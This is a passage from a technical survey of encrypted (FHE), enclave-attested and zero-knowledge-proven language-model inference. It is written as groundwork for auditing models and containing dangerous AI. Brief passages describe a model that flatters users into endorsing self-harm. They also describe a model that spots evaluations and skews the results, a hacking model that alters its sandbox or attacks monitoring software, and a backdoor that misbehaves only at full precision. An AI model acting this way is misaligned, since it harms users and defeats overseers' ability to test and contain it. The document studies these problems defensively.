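Themis, from September 2026, is 4.5 times as fast as the THOR-style baseline with the same weights, prompt and encryption settings. Both timings cover only the 32 layers on the server and leave out the hospital's own work.

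*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports the shortest times for Llama-3-8B on H100s. It rebuilds Park and colleagues' method and adds a compiler that plans how to divide the work among GPUs. The method matters at least as much as the compiler. When TurboFHE ran a program written for *Cerium* (2025), an earlier multi-GPU system, it took 10.6 seconds per layer on one H100, compared with about 3 seconds for Park and colleagues' method. Eight GPUs are only 3.7 times as fast as one because many of the bootstrapping steps must run one after another.

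Themis may be less secure than TurboFHE. Both use polynomials of this size, for which a larger modulus (the number at which results wrap round) makes the encryption easier to break. TurboFHE keeps its modulus to at most 1,747 bits, and Cachemir uses 1,763 bits to reach the standard security level. Themis's modulus comes to about 2,200 bits, so Themis appears to fall short of that level.

Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) focus on generation in *Cachemir*. Their server stores encrypted intermediate results for earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. They added up the times of the separate steps to get 1.61 minutes per token for an answer that brings the text to 512 tokens. At that rate, an answer of 100 tokens would take 2.7 hours. Bootstrapping accounts for almost 60% of the time. A new token has only 4,096 numbers, far too few to fill a ciphertext's slots, so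 producing one token takes about as long as TurboFHE needs to read 128. ROSETTA is 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast as Cachemir, depending on the model.

The polynomials do little harm to the model's quality, which researchers usually measure by perplexity (lower when a model predicts text better). Cachemir's polynomials left Llama-3-8B's perplexity on a standard test unchanged at 8.83, and those in Themis raised it from 12.67 to 12.79 on a small sample of about 1,000 tokens. These figures were measured without encryption. Fan and colleagues' table has only the placeholder "XXX" for the encrypted run, although they report that the encrypted model produced the expected next token in each of three runs on one prompt. You and colleagues compared the decrypted numbers after the last layer with the correct ones and found a relative error of 0.035%. That is good evidence that the model can process a prompt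 accurately under encryption, but nobody in this group has tested whether errors build up over a long encrypted answer.

### An estimate of the overhead

These papers seldom report how long the same GPU would take without encryption, but a lower limit is easy to estimate. An unencrypted run has to read every weight from memory at least once, and 8 billion weights at two bytes each take up 16 GB. An H100 can read 3.35 TB per second, so reading them takes about 5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for 128 tokens fits into about the same time.

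By this estimate, TurboFHE on one H100 takes about 20,000 times as long as an unprotected run, and Themis about 75,000 times. Cachemir used an A100, which needs about 8 milliseconds to read the weights, so its overhead is about 12,000 times. Unprotected runs with ordinary software are slower than this estimate assumes, so the true ratios are probably somewhat lower. The *SoK* survey by Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) also finds a gap of roughly four orders of magnitude.

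The overhead in cost can be larger than this overhead in waiting time, because an ordinary server generates tokens for many users at once and reads the weights only once for all of them. With 100 users, an A100 would spend less than 0.1 milliseconds per token. If the encrypted server handled one user at a time, each token would cost about a million times as much as on the ordinary server.

### Who is protected, and from whom

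All these systems hide the user's prompt from the server, though the server learns its length. The server holds the weights unencrypted. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public, while Cachemir and ROSETTA are designed to keep them secret from the user.

Running the model on encrypted prompts suits a hospital that trusts the AI company to do its job but not to see patient records. The papers assume that the server is honest-but-curious, meaning that it follows the protocol but may try to learn from the data it handles, so the hospital would need a separate proof that the server computed correctly.

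Even the prompt is often only partly protected. Al Badawi and colleagues reviewed 20 systems that use CKKS to run models of up to 8 billion weights. Only a fifth of the systems run a standard, unmodified model and keep the whole prompt encrypted. In their longest test, for example, Park and colleagues encrypted only the last 128 of 4,096 tokens, reasoning that a user can put general instructions first and sensitive details at the end.

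### What a box for a dangerous model would add

Christiano's box hides the program from the host, so the weights would need to be encrypted, and every multiplication by a weight would involve two ciphertexts. Themis's times give a rough idea of how much slower this would be. It takes 3.02 seconds to do about 15 billion multiplications by unencrypted weights in one part of a layer, and 0.34 seconds to do about 67 million multiplications between encrypted numbers in attention, so each multiplication between encrypted numbers takes about 25 times as long. At that rate, reading 128 tokens would take over an hour instead of six minutes. Better methods for multiplying large encrypted matrices might reduce this, and Park and colleagues mention some recent ones.

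Encrypting the weights would also increase memory use. Cachemir's encoded weights already take hundreds of gigabytes, and a ciphertext has two polynomials where an encoded weight has one. None of the systems in the table encrypts the weights. PUMA hid the weights of a model of similar size, but it used MPC instead of FHE.

The box would also have to generate long answers without the key holder's help. If the key holder decrypts each token and sends back the next one, every token gives the AI a channel to the outside. So the server would have to choose each token under encryption, as MOAI does, and then look up its embedding without knowing which token it is. A task that needs 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take Cachemir about 11 days, even with unencrypted weights and without accounting for the growing text. The stored intermediate results take 17 GB for every 1,024 tokens. The papers have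 not shown an encrypted run of this length.

A dangerous model would probably also be much larger than Llama-3-8B. If Cachemir's time per token grew in proportion to the number of weights, it would rise from 97 seconds to more than three hours on one GPU for a model with a trillion weights. Many large models reduce computation by using only some of their weights for each token, but a host that cannot see which ones are in use would normally have to compute with all of them.

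Encrypted training is much further away, and none of these systems does it. At TurboFHE's speed, one H100 would need about 23,000 years just to run a trillion tokens through the model, and developers train such models on more text than that. Training also requires computing and applying an update to every weight, all under encryption.

### How well the cost argument holds up

The forum post *FHE Can't Save Us* argues that these overheads rule out cryptographic boxing. Its conclusion is more convincing than some of its supporting numbers.

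The measured overhead falls within the post's range of 1,000 to 1,000,000, but the range is so wide that almost any result would. The post also says that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit integers takes about nine seconds, compared with nanoseconds for ordinary ones, which would be a factor of billions and well above its own range. In one step, Themis multiplies about 1.8 million pairs of encrypted numbers (128 × 14,336) in 0.02 seconds, or about 11 nanoseconds per pair. The two figures are not entirely comparable, because CKKS gives approximate results and a single multiplication alone would take far longer than 11 nanoseconds. But language models need millions of approximate multiplications at once, so the nine-second figure does not apply to them.

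The post's formula is a bigger problem. It gives the cost of FHE as roughly

λ⁴ × 2^L,

where λ is the security level, typically 128, and L is the number of operations that have to happen one after another. The polynomials in Themis alone add up to a depth of 1,290 multiplications over the 32 layers. Since 2^1290 is a number with 389 digits, the formula would put even this small model beyond any conceivable computer, yet Themis finishes in about six minutes.

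Exponential growth of this kind occurs in a simple scheme without bootstrapping, such as the one Gentry uses as an illustration, where each multiplication doubles the number of bits of noise. With bootstrapping, the amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to the depth, as it does on an ordinary computer, but with a much larger constant factor.

The post's economic argument does not depend on the formula. Companies fund AI development with the money they expect to earn from deploying the results, and a box restricts deployment. The post concludes that no company is likely to accept even a tenfold overhead voluntarily, and that governments lack the coordination to impose it.

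This argument is persuasive for training and for any model that serves customers all day. It is weaker for the use Christiano had in mind, where people run a finished model a few times to answer a question they cannot answer safely any other way. A 100-token answer from Llama-3-8B takes 2.7 hours of GPU time, which costs very little. Encrypted weights and a much larger model would raise the cost by several orders of magnitude, but a government might still pay it for an important enough question. A company would fall behind its competitors if it boxed every model, but it could box a single suspicious one and mostly lose time.

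### Dedicated chips and compilers

According to the post, special hardware would help only slightly, because encryption increases the amount of data and the number of operations by a factor of roughly 100 to 1,000 on any chip. This estimate fits the 600-fold growth in Themis. But part of the overhead comes from using chips designed for other work. Cachemir ran 158 times as fast on a GPU as on an ordinary processor.

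In early 2026 Intel demonstrated Heracles, a chip built only for FHE arithmetic. According to 3DTested's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it*, it ran FHE operations 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as a 24-core Intel server processor. The best language-model results already use GPUs, so the gain over those would be much smaller. If Cachemir's 158-fold gain held for the same operations, Heracles would be about 7 to 35 times as fast as a GPU, and TurboFHE's overhead would fall from 20,000 to between 600 and 3,000. This is a very rough guess, because the two comparisons used different processors and different work. In one demonstration, Intel used Heracles to check an encrypted vote, a far smaller task than running a language model. ITdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* describes the chip as a scalable proof of concept and not yet a useful accelerator.

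Compilers mainly save labour. Kun (2026) explains in *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* that turning an ordinary program into an efficient FHE program normally takes a team of cryptographers. Google's open-source compiler HEIR converts a trained model automatically. HEIR's four demonstrations recommend content, detect credit card fraud, spot unusual network traffic and recognise a spoken trigger word. All run on a single processor thread, and none is a language model. Google is also working with four companies that build FHE chips. For Llama-3-8B, TurboFHE's automatic plans were up to 1.24 times as fast as those experts wrote by hand for Cerium.

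Better algorithms have recently brought larger gains. Park and colleagues report that Cerium took 295 seconds to read 128 tokens with Llama-3-8B on eight H100s. Less than a year later, TurboFHE took 25.3 seconds on the same number of H100s. Another two or three improvements of that size would make encrypted prompts practical for many users, though a box would also need encrypted weights, which add more computation.

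## Auditing a model inside protected hardware

The fastest FHE system for Llama-3-8B makes the model about 20,000 times slower. A trusted execution environment (TEE) avoids most of that overhead but requires trusting the chip maker.

This could solve an old problem for auditors, who usually have to send their test questions to the developer's servers. The developer could then train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make later scores mean little. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models it examined. An auditor could keep the questions secret by running the model on its own machines, but developers rarely hand over their weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights just to protect a test.

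### From encrypted upload to signed score

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) proposes that the developer and the auditor both send their secrets to a TEE. The TEE starts from a published software image and generates a new key pair. The chip then signs a statement containing the public key and a hash of the image. The developer checks the signature, compares the hash with the one it expects, and encrypts the weights so that only this TEE can decrypt them. The auditor does the same with the test questions and the code that runs the test, which it has agreed with a regulator beforehand.

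The TEE decrypts both packages and computes their hashes. It runs the test in a sandbox so that neither party's code can interfere with the record of the result. The test produces a single result, such as 257 correct answers out of 500. The TEE signs a record that ties this result to the hashes of the model and the test, posts it to a public log and shuts down.

Releasing only one number also protects the weights. A score out of 500 carries at most nine bits, so a dishonest auditor could not use it to smuggle out a model with billions of weights. Christiano used the same counting for boxed AIs.

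The hospital from the first section still needs to know that it is using the model that passed. When it wants an answer, another TEE downloads the audit record and the developer loads the weights again. If their hash differs from the one in the record, the TEE stops. Otherwise, the hospital sends an encrypted prompt and receives an answer and a signed record linking the model, audit result, prompt and answer. The hospital can show this record to a regulator if the answer reveals a problem that the audit missed. The protocol does not prevent users from learning something about the weights by asking many questions.

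If a model is too large for the TEE, an optional step is to shrink it by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantisation. The TEE can do this itself and sign a record that the small model came from the large one. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the developer could then deploy the large model based on the small one's audit. This is a weak point because the record doesn't prove that the two models behave alike. A developer could in principle train a model that misbehaves only at full precision.

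### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE that runs on ordinary processors. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, with each weight stored in 4 bits, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic conversations. For comparison, they also ran the 4-bit model without an enclave and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

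| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The paper gives the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure compares the unprotected four-core machine ($2.61) with the GPU ($0.12). The enclave multiplies that cost by a further 2.2, so the protected audit costs about 48 times as much as the GPU run.

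The protection itself accounts for little of that 2.2-fold cost. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only 10% slower, but giving it four cores meant renting an eight-core machine at twice the price.

The enclave did not cause the gap in accuracy either, since the unprotected runs on ordinary processors scored about the same. With 500 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, enough to explain the differences among those three runs. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap between 51.4% and 58.9% to lower-precision weights and a difference in context size, the amount of text the model can take in at once.

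Some of the lost marks were for answers in the wrong format. Excluding answers the software could not read raises the enclave's score to 57.4%. The paper reports a score of 54.6% for the GPU as well, so its 58.9% may already exclude unreadable answers. In that case, the real gap is only 1.5 points. On the safety benchmark, 12 of the enclave's 500 answers were toxic, compared with 13 of the GPU's.

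Speed was the larger obstacle. At 1.84 tokens per second, writing 500 summaries of typical length takes almost three hours, so a large set of tests would take weeks. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version on protected GPUs might cut the overhead to about fivefold.

### Protected GPUs in 2025 and 2026

Later measurements are much better than that estimate. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with a protected mode. It works with a TEE on the main processor, and the two encrypt everything they send each other.

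*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that protection reduced an H100 GPU's throughput by 4 to 8%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found larger losses on the same type of GPU, equal to 15.0% of normal speed for a model with 7 billion weights and 17.5% for one with 30 billion. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the protected speed.

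Software explains much of the variation, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), by Asad and Grunseid of the company Confidential.ai. In their tests of the newer B200, the GPU's own calculations barely slowed down, but each instruction from the main processor took about 12 microseconds longer to arrive. In one test, a step of text generation involved about 185 instructions and took 6.8 milliseconds instead of 4.5. Software that bundles the instructions and copies results in the background removes nearly all of this delay.

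| Measurement | Hardware | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 15.0–17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | One B200 | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | One B200 | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | Eight B200s | About 3% |

When Schnabl and colleagues wrote their paper, protected mode did not yet work across several GPUs. Asad and Grunseid have since run a model with 229 billion weights on eight B200 GPUs that encrypted the traffic between them. Performance fell by 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens, but by only 1.1% for answers of 2,048. The loss on a multiple-choice test, where answers are a few tokens long, would probably be at the high end, but even a 14% loss matters little to an auditor.

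Together, the eight GPUs have almost 1.5 TB of usable memory. That is enough for a model with a trillion one-byte weights, so memory no longer limits protected audits to small models. Asad and Grunseid also trained models on the same machine, with an overhead of 10 to 13% in the recommended settings.

Models spread over several machines are harder to protect. Protected mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network, so data must take a slower route through the main processor. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the slowdown. NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 is supposed to remove this limit within a rack. NVIDIA calls it the first TEE that covers a whole rack, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every link among 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. It has since entered production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*.

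### Evaluations that have used protected hardware

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried a protected evaluation with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that Anthropic and the institute used stand-ins for their real secrets. Anthropic provided GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and the institute provided five rows of a public biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time preparing, reviewing and approving the computation.

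The first evaluations with real secrets came in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that outside evaluators tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their prompts. The model, a light version of Gemini, ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud.

One evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that studies AI auditing. It used prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve set of the safety benchmark AILuminate and covering topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI decrypted the model's answers, and its staff judged them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts, which tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind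 evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers in either test.

OpenMined's software, PySyft, runs a computation only after both sides have approved the code, which is awkward if the code is a trade secret. The solution is to let each party black out parts of its code, while the software checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. For example, a function that adds two tables of numbers cannot send data anywhere, so an auditor can approve it without knowing how the hidden code uses it.

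*Double Blind Evals* reports no scores, so the pilot shows that two organisations can complete such an evaluation, but not how safe the model is. The pilot also didn't measure the overhead, and the paper's figure of less than 5% comes from NVIDIA. As in 2024, the legal agreements and code reviews took more effort than the computing.

NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces a joint research agreement between OpenMined and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The agreement covers methods for testing models when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential.

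### Trust in the chip maker and the cloud company

A TEE's evidence depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip derives its signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates confirming that the key belongs to a genuine chip. If the secrets leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to sign the certificates, the chip's signatures no longer prove anything.

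The manufacturer also writes the chip's lowest layer of software, which is closed to outsiders. Trask and colleagues find this tolerable, because every customer gets the same version and a cloud company cannot alter it to target one auditor.

Schnabl and colleagues argue that a cloud company and a chip maker would have to collude to break the protection. This is reassuring if the two are separate companies with little reason to cheat together, but Amazon filled both roles in the researchers' prototype.

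In the Gemini pilot, Intel and NVIDIA made the chips, but Google developed the model, owned the cloud, and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation report. The model used some of Google's private functions, which the team found too difficult to replace, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code that handled its prompts. An outsider also could not rebuild the operating system from its public source and get the same hash, because each build includes a private signing key. The pilot therefore gives good protection against prompts accidentally ending up in Google's training data, but weaker protection against deliberate attempts by Google to read them.

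Physical attacks have already broken the guarantees of some hardware in current use. The attestation identifies the version of the chip's software, so auditors can reject versions with known flaws, but unpublished flaws remain a risk. An auditor who distrusts the developer would also be safer using a machine housed outside the developer's buildings.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on chips from several manufacturers. This would make the result harder to fake, because an attacker would have to break all the chips to fool a verifier who checks every signature. But it would also put the model's weights and the audit questions at greater risk, since a thief could steal them by breaking any one chip.

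Trask and colleagues also speculate that attestation could help with testing models that are good at hacking. If such a model altered its own sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. But an ordinary attestation covers only the software present at launch. To catch later changes, the TEE would need extra software that keeps checking, and the model might attack that software too.

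### What a fixed test misses

A signed score shows that a particular model got a particular result on a particular test, but not that the test was any good. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) makes the same point about a similar system for scoring grant applications, where attestation can prove which model and scoring rules the agency used but not that the score was fair.

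The audit record also has to cover more than the weights, because a model's behaviour depends on the instructions, tools and memory its developer gives it. If the record identified only the weights, a developer could add new tools after the test and still show customers the old score. Bicakci's records include the scoring rules and the prompt template.

A test can find only the problems it looks for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) points out that the worst behaviour found in a test is only a lower limit on how badly a model can behave. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests missed that a version of GPT-4o flattered users so much that it endorsed unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. In a large competition the same year, participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems.

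People find such weaknesses by basing each question on the previous answers, which they can't do if the protocol releases only one number at the end. An auditor who sees every answer, as AVERI did, can write better questions for the next round, but each round may need new approvals. If every round took 28 minutes, as in the 2024 pilot, an auditor could run about 17 in a working day. The parties could instead approve a program that lets the auditor chat freely with the model, but every answer would then release far more than nine bits from the TEE.

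Auditors may also want to examine the model's internals, for instance to check whether the values it computes internally show that it is lying. A TEE can run code that does this and release only a summary. But to write the code, the auditor has to know how the model is built, which the developer may want to hide. Such work also tends to be exploratory, so auditors may not know what to look for until they see the first results.

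Some models change their behaviour when they detect a test. Casper and Mindermann describe an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies deceptive AI. The model commented on being tested so often that Apollo concluded the results were not reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Protected hardware does not solve this problem, because it hides the questions from the developer but not from the model, which can still detect that they look artificial.

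The last step of *Attestable Audits* offers a partial remedy. An auditor could pose as an ordinary customer and mix test questions with realistic work. The developer could not read the prompts, and the signed records would prove which model had answered. The auditor would still have to write test questions that the model could not distinguish from real customers' requests.

### Evaluators inside the companies

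Evaluators who work inside a company can investigate questions that no set of prompts could answer, such as how the company responds when it finds worrying behaviour in a model. Casper and Mindermann write that the risk depends largely on this response. The company might escalate the problem and fix it, or play it down to focus on other priorities. Evaluators who can read internal documents and question staff have a chance of finding out which happened.

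Casper and Mindermann describe a consensus among researchers that deeper access to models and the organisations behind them allows closer scrutiny. But audits of companies' safety processes and direct access to model weights are still uncommon. According to Trask and colleagues, such access tends to go only to evaluators with close ties to the developer, such as its employees. These evaluators can explore the model freely, but their ties may make it harder for them to criticise the company.

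When evaluators work inside a company, outsiders who cannot see the evidence have to trust the evaluators' judgment. An audit in a trusted execution environment (TEE) produces a signed score that anyone who trusts the chip can check. Both methods need the company's continued cooperation, since it has to give evaluators access or supply the weights for the TEE audit.

An evaluator inside the company could also use a TEE. After learning from internal documents which dangers matter most, the evaluator could write a test for them and run it without showing the company the questions. The signed record would let customers check that they were using the model the evaluator had tested. Evaluators the company will not let in, such as a university or a foreign government, could also use a TEE to run a secret test on a model whose weights they would never be allowed to see.

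## Proving that an answer came from a committed model

The signed record from a TEE is convincing only to people who trust the chip. A zero-knowledge proof can link an answer to a published commitment without special hardware, and anyone can check it later without having the weights. The hospital would receive a proof with its summary, and its own software would accept or reject the proof. The obstacle has been time, since making such a proof used to take at least a thousand times as long as running the model. By late 2026, the best systems had cut this to less than a hundred times as long.

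Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes two kinds of cheating that these proofs would expose. A routing service might secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might tamper with the reply on its way to the user. Users cannot reliably detect either from the text alone, because a substitute model may also write well.

### Committing to the weights and replacing decimals with integers

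The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, usually a Merkle tree. It cuts the encoded weights into pieces, hashes each piece, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one short value remains. Later it can reveal a single piece along with the few hashes that connect it to that value. Anyone can recompute the value from these and confirm that the piece belongs to the committed model.

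The next problem is that language models normally compute with floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. On a machine that keeps three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 does the same. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU's order of addition depends on its software and on how many requests it handles together. The same weights and prompt can therefore give slightly different results, so the equation y = f(x, w) has no single right answer to prove. If one token changes, every later token can change too.

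Proof systems therefore replace the model with a version that uses only integers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) rounds every weight to an integer between −127 and 127 and fixes in advance how every later step rounds, so that each prompt has exactly one correct output. *BITS UNDER ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) estimates that imitating floating-point arithmetic inside a proof could make the proof more than 1,200 times slower.

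The integers in a proof wrap round at a prime number p. If p is 101, 5 and 106 count as the same number, so a dishonest prover could swap one for the other without failing any check. In Sable, p is about 2.1 billion, and Solberg's rules keep every intermediate result too small to wrap. The largest sums in its matrix products, for example, have 2^15 terms and stay below 2^29, about a quarter of p.

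### Checking a sum with sumcheck

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, and every entry of a matrix product is a sum. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds.

Suppose a neuron has the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 and receives the inputs 2, 3, 2 and 3. The prover claims that its output is 1 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 26. Label the four positions with two bits (x, y), in the order (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1). The weights then follow the formula 1 + x + 2y and the inputs follow 2 + x, so 26 should be the sum over the four positions of

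h(x, y) = (1 + x + 2y)(2 + x).

Such a formula exists for any four numbers if it can also include a multiple of xy. The formula also has values at other points, such as x = 5, and the protocol uses them. The arithmetic here wraps around at 101.

In the first round, the prover adds up the terms for y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x open. It sends the result,

q₁(x) = 8 + 8x + 2x².

The verifier checks that q₁(0) + q₁(1) = 8 + 18 = 26. It then picks a random number, say 5, and computes q₁(5) = 98. The prover now has to show that h(5, 0) + h(5, 1) = 98.

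In the second round, the prover sends q₂(y) = 42 + 14y. The verifier checks that q₂(0) + q₂(1) = 42 + 56 = 98, picks another random number, say 3, and computes q₂(3) = 84.

Only one value is left to check, h(5, 3), which should be 84. At this point the weight formula gives 1 + 5 + 6 = 12 and the input formula gives 2 + 5 = 7, and 12 × 7 = 84. The verifier does not know the weights, so the prover opens the commitment at (5, 3) to show that the committed weights give 12. If the inputs come from the prompt, the verifier can compute the 7 itself. Otherwise the 7 becomes a claim about the previous layer's output, which another sumcheck proves, and this repeats layer by layer back to the prompt.

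Now suppose the prover claims 27. In the first round it has to send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 27, such as 8 + 9x + 2x². At x = 5 this gives 103, which wraps round to 2, whereas the true value is 98. The prover must then defend another false claim. It can avoid this only if the verifier picks a point where the false polynomial agrees with the true one, and two different quadratics agree at no more than two points. Over both rounds, its chance of success is at most 4 in 101. Sable picks its random numbers from about 2^124 possibilities. A sum of a million such terms takes 20 rounds, so the verifier would accept a false claim with a probability of at most 40 in 2^124.

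The hospital does not have to be online for this exchange. The prover generates each random number by hashing everything it has sent so far, so it cannot know the number before choosing its message.

Sumcheck can also check a whole matrix product at once by testing a random combination of its entries. The prover's extra work then grows with the number of entries in the two matrices rather than the number of multiplications. Solberg's main test model is Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion weights. One of its matrices measures 5,120 by 27,648. Multiplying it by the matrix of values for 4,096 tokens takes about 580 billion multiplications, but the two matrices together have only 163 million entries.

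### Looking up nonlinear functions

Exponentials, square roots and rounding are harder to write as additions and multiplications. The FHE systems for Llama-3-8B approximate such functions with polynomials, but a proof system can use tables instead. The inputs are integers in a limited range, so the designer can list every valid pair of input and output in advance. The prover then shows that each pair it used appears in the table.

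Sable does this with a method called LogUp. It first uses random multipliers to combine each pair into one number. Suppose the table contains 10, 20 and 30, and the model looked up 10, 30 and 10. Then, for any Z,

1/(Z − 10) + 1/(Z − 30) + 1/(Z − 10) = 2/(Z − 10) + 0/(Z − 20) + 1/(Z − 30).

The left side has a fraction for each lookup. The right side has one for each table entry, multiplied by the number of times the prover claims to have used that entry. If the prover had used 25, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 25), which no choice of counts on the right could match. The verifier tests the equation at a random Z, using more sumchecks to add up the fractions.

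Wrapping also lets a prover hide a false lookup by repeating it p times, because the p fractions then add up to zero. Sable makes about 108 billion lookups for 4,096 tokens, roughly 50 times p, so this could happen in practice. Solberg prevents it by splitting the lookups into 103 groups, each smaller than p.

### Where the computing time goes

Proving matrix products with sumcheck takes little computation, so most of the overhead comes from elsewhere. The prover has to commit to the intermediate values as well as the weights. Otherwise, it could change the intermediate values partway through. For 4,096 tokens, Sable commits to 117 billion numbers, 34 billion of which are weights.

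Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) add in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that AI chips get their speed from low-precision matrix arithmetic, which most proof systems can't use. If the data exceed the GPU's memory, the prover also has to move them in and out or recompute them. The researchers measured six proof systems and found no single dominant bottleneck. When they proved steps of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), the work of opening the commitments to fixed weights stayed nearly constant between 64 and 2,048 tokens, while the work on intermediate values grew.

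Sable's proving times follow a similar pattern. Proving four 4,096-token texts together takes only 2.74 times as long as proving one, partly because they share the work on the weights. Proving a single 16,384-token text takes 1.57 times as long as proving the four short ones together, because attention compares every token with all the earlier ones in the same text.

Adding processors doesn't always make proving faster. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) tested zkGPT, an earlier system, on a 192-core machine and found that it got no faster beyond 16 threads because it was waiting for memory. They split the proof into parts that cover different layers or different stretches of text, so that separate processors can work on them at the same time. Neighbouring parts share a commitment to the values that pass between them, which prevents the prover from changing those values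 between parts. Splitting the proof made proving up to 6.84 times faster.

### From zkLLM to the systems of 2026

General-purpose proof software was never practical for large models. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) estimates that proving one run of Llama-2-7B with such software could take hundreds of hours. In 2024 a specialised system, zkLLM, proved a run of a 13-billion-weight model on 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on one A100 GPU, or 0.39 seconds per token. The proof was smaller than 200 KB and kept the weights secret.

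Four systems from 2026 take different approaches. Sable proves every step exactly but does not hide the weights. FlashProve, from Anthropic and academic researchers, hides them. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, of which each token uses about 17 billion. The prover processes only the weights in use and streams them from the computer's main memory, so one GPU is enough.

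In *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), the provider runs its normal floating-point model, records intermediate values, and later proves a random sample of the steps. The paper comes from an independent researcher, not from Anthropic. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately and links the proofs with commitments.

| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Time to verify | Weights hidden? |
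|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | One RTX PRO 6000 | 15–24 ms per token | 135–346 MiB | 19–40 s | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | One H100 | 9 ms per token, in batches of 24 texts | 18.8 MB | 17–21 s | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion weights | One RTX 6000D | 450 s per proof | 8 MiB | 10 ms | Intended, but not yet proved for this version |
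| NanoZK | GPT-2, 124 million weights | GPU (projection) | 14 minutes per run | 83 KB | 22 ms or more per part | Yes |

Solberg reports that Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per weight per token. For a model with 32 billion weights, that is about 15 to 24 milliseconds per token, which matches the measured times. The shortest proof, for 4,096 tokens, took 92.5 seconds and would cost 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. zkLLM took 30.2 picoseconds per weight per token, 40 to 64 times as long, though it ran on an older GPU and also hid the weights. Xia and colleagues list a commercial system, Attestable, that takes 19 milliseconds per token for a model with 31 billion weights on one H100, which is within Sable's range. Its proofs are 4.4 to 7.9 MiB.

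NanoZK's times are much less certain. Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128, meaning that each token is represented by 128 numbers. Proving one layer of that width took 94 seconds on an ordinary processor. GPT-2 has a width of 768 and Llama-3-8B has 4,096. Proving the attention step alone took 0.9 seconds at width 16 and 184 seconds at width 256, where checking the proof took another 3.4 seconds. The 14 minutes for GPT-2 assumes a GPU 15 to 30 times as fast at the main cryptographic operation. NanoZK's strength is its tiny proofs, which would suit an auditor who can wait for them.

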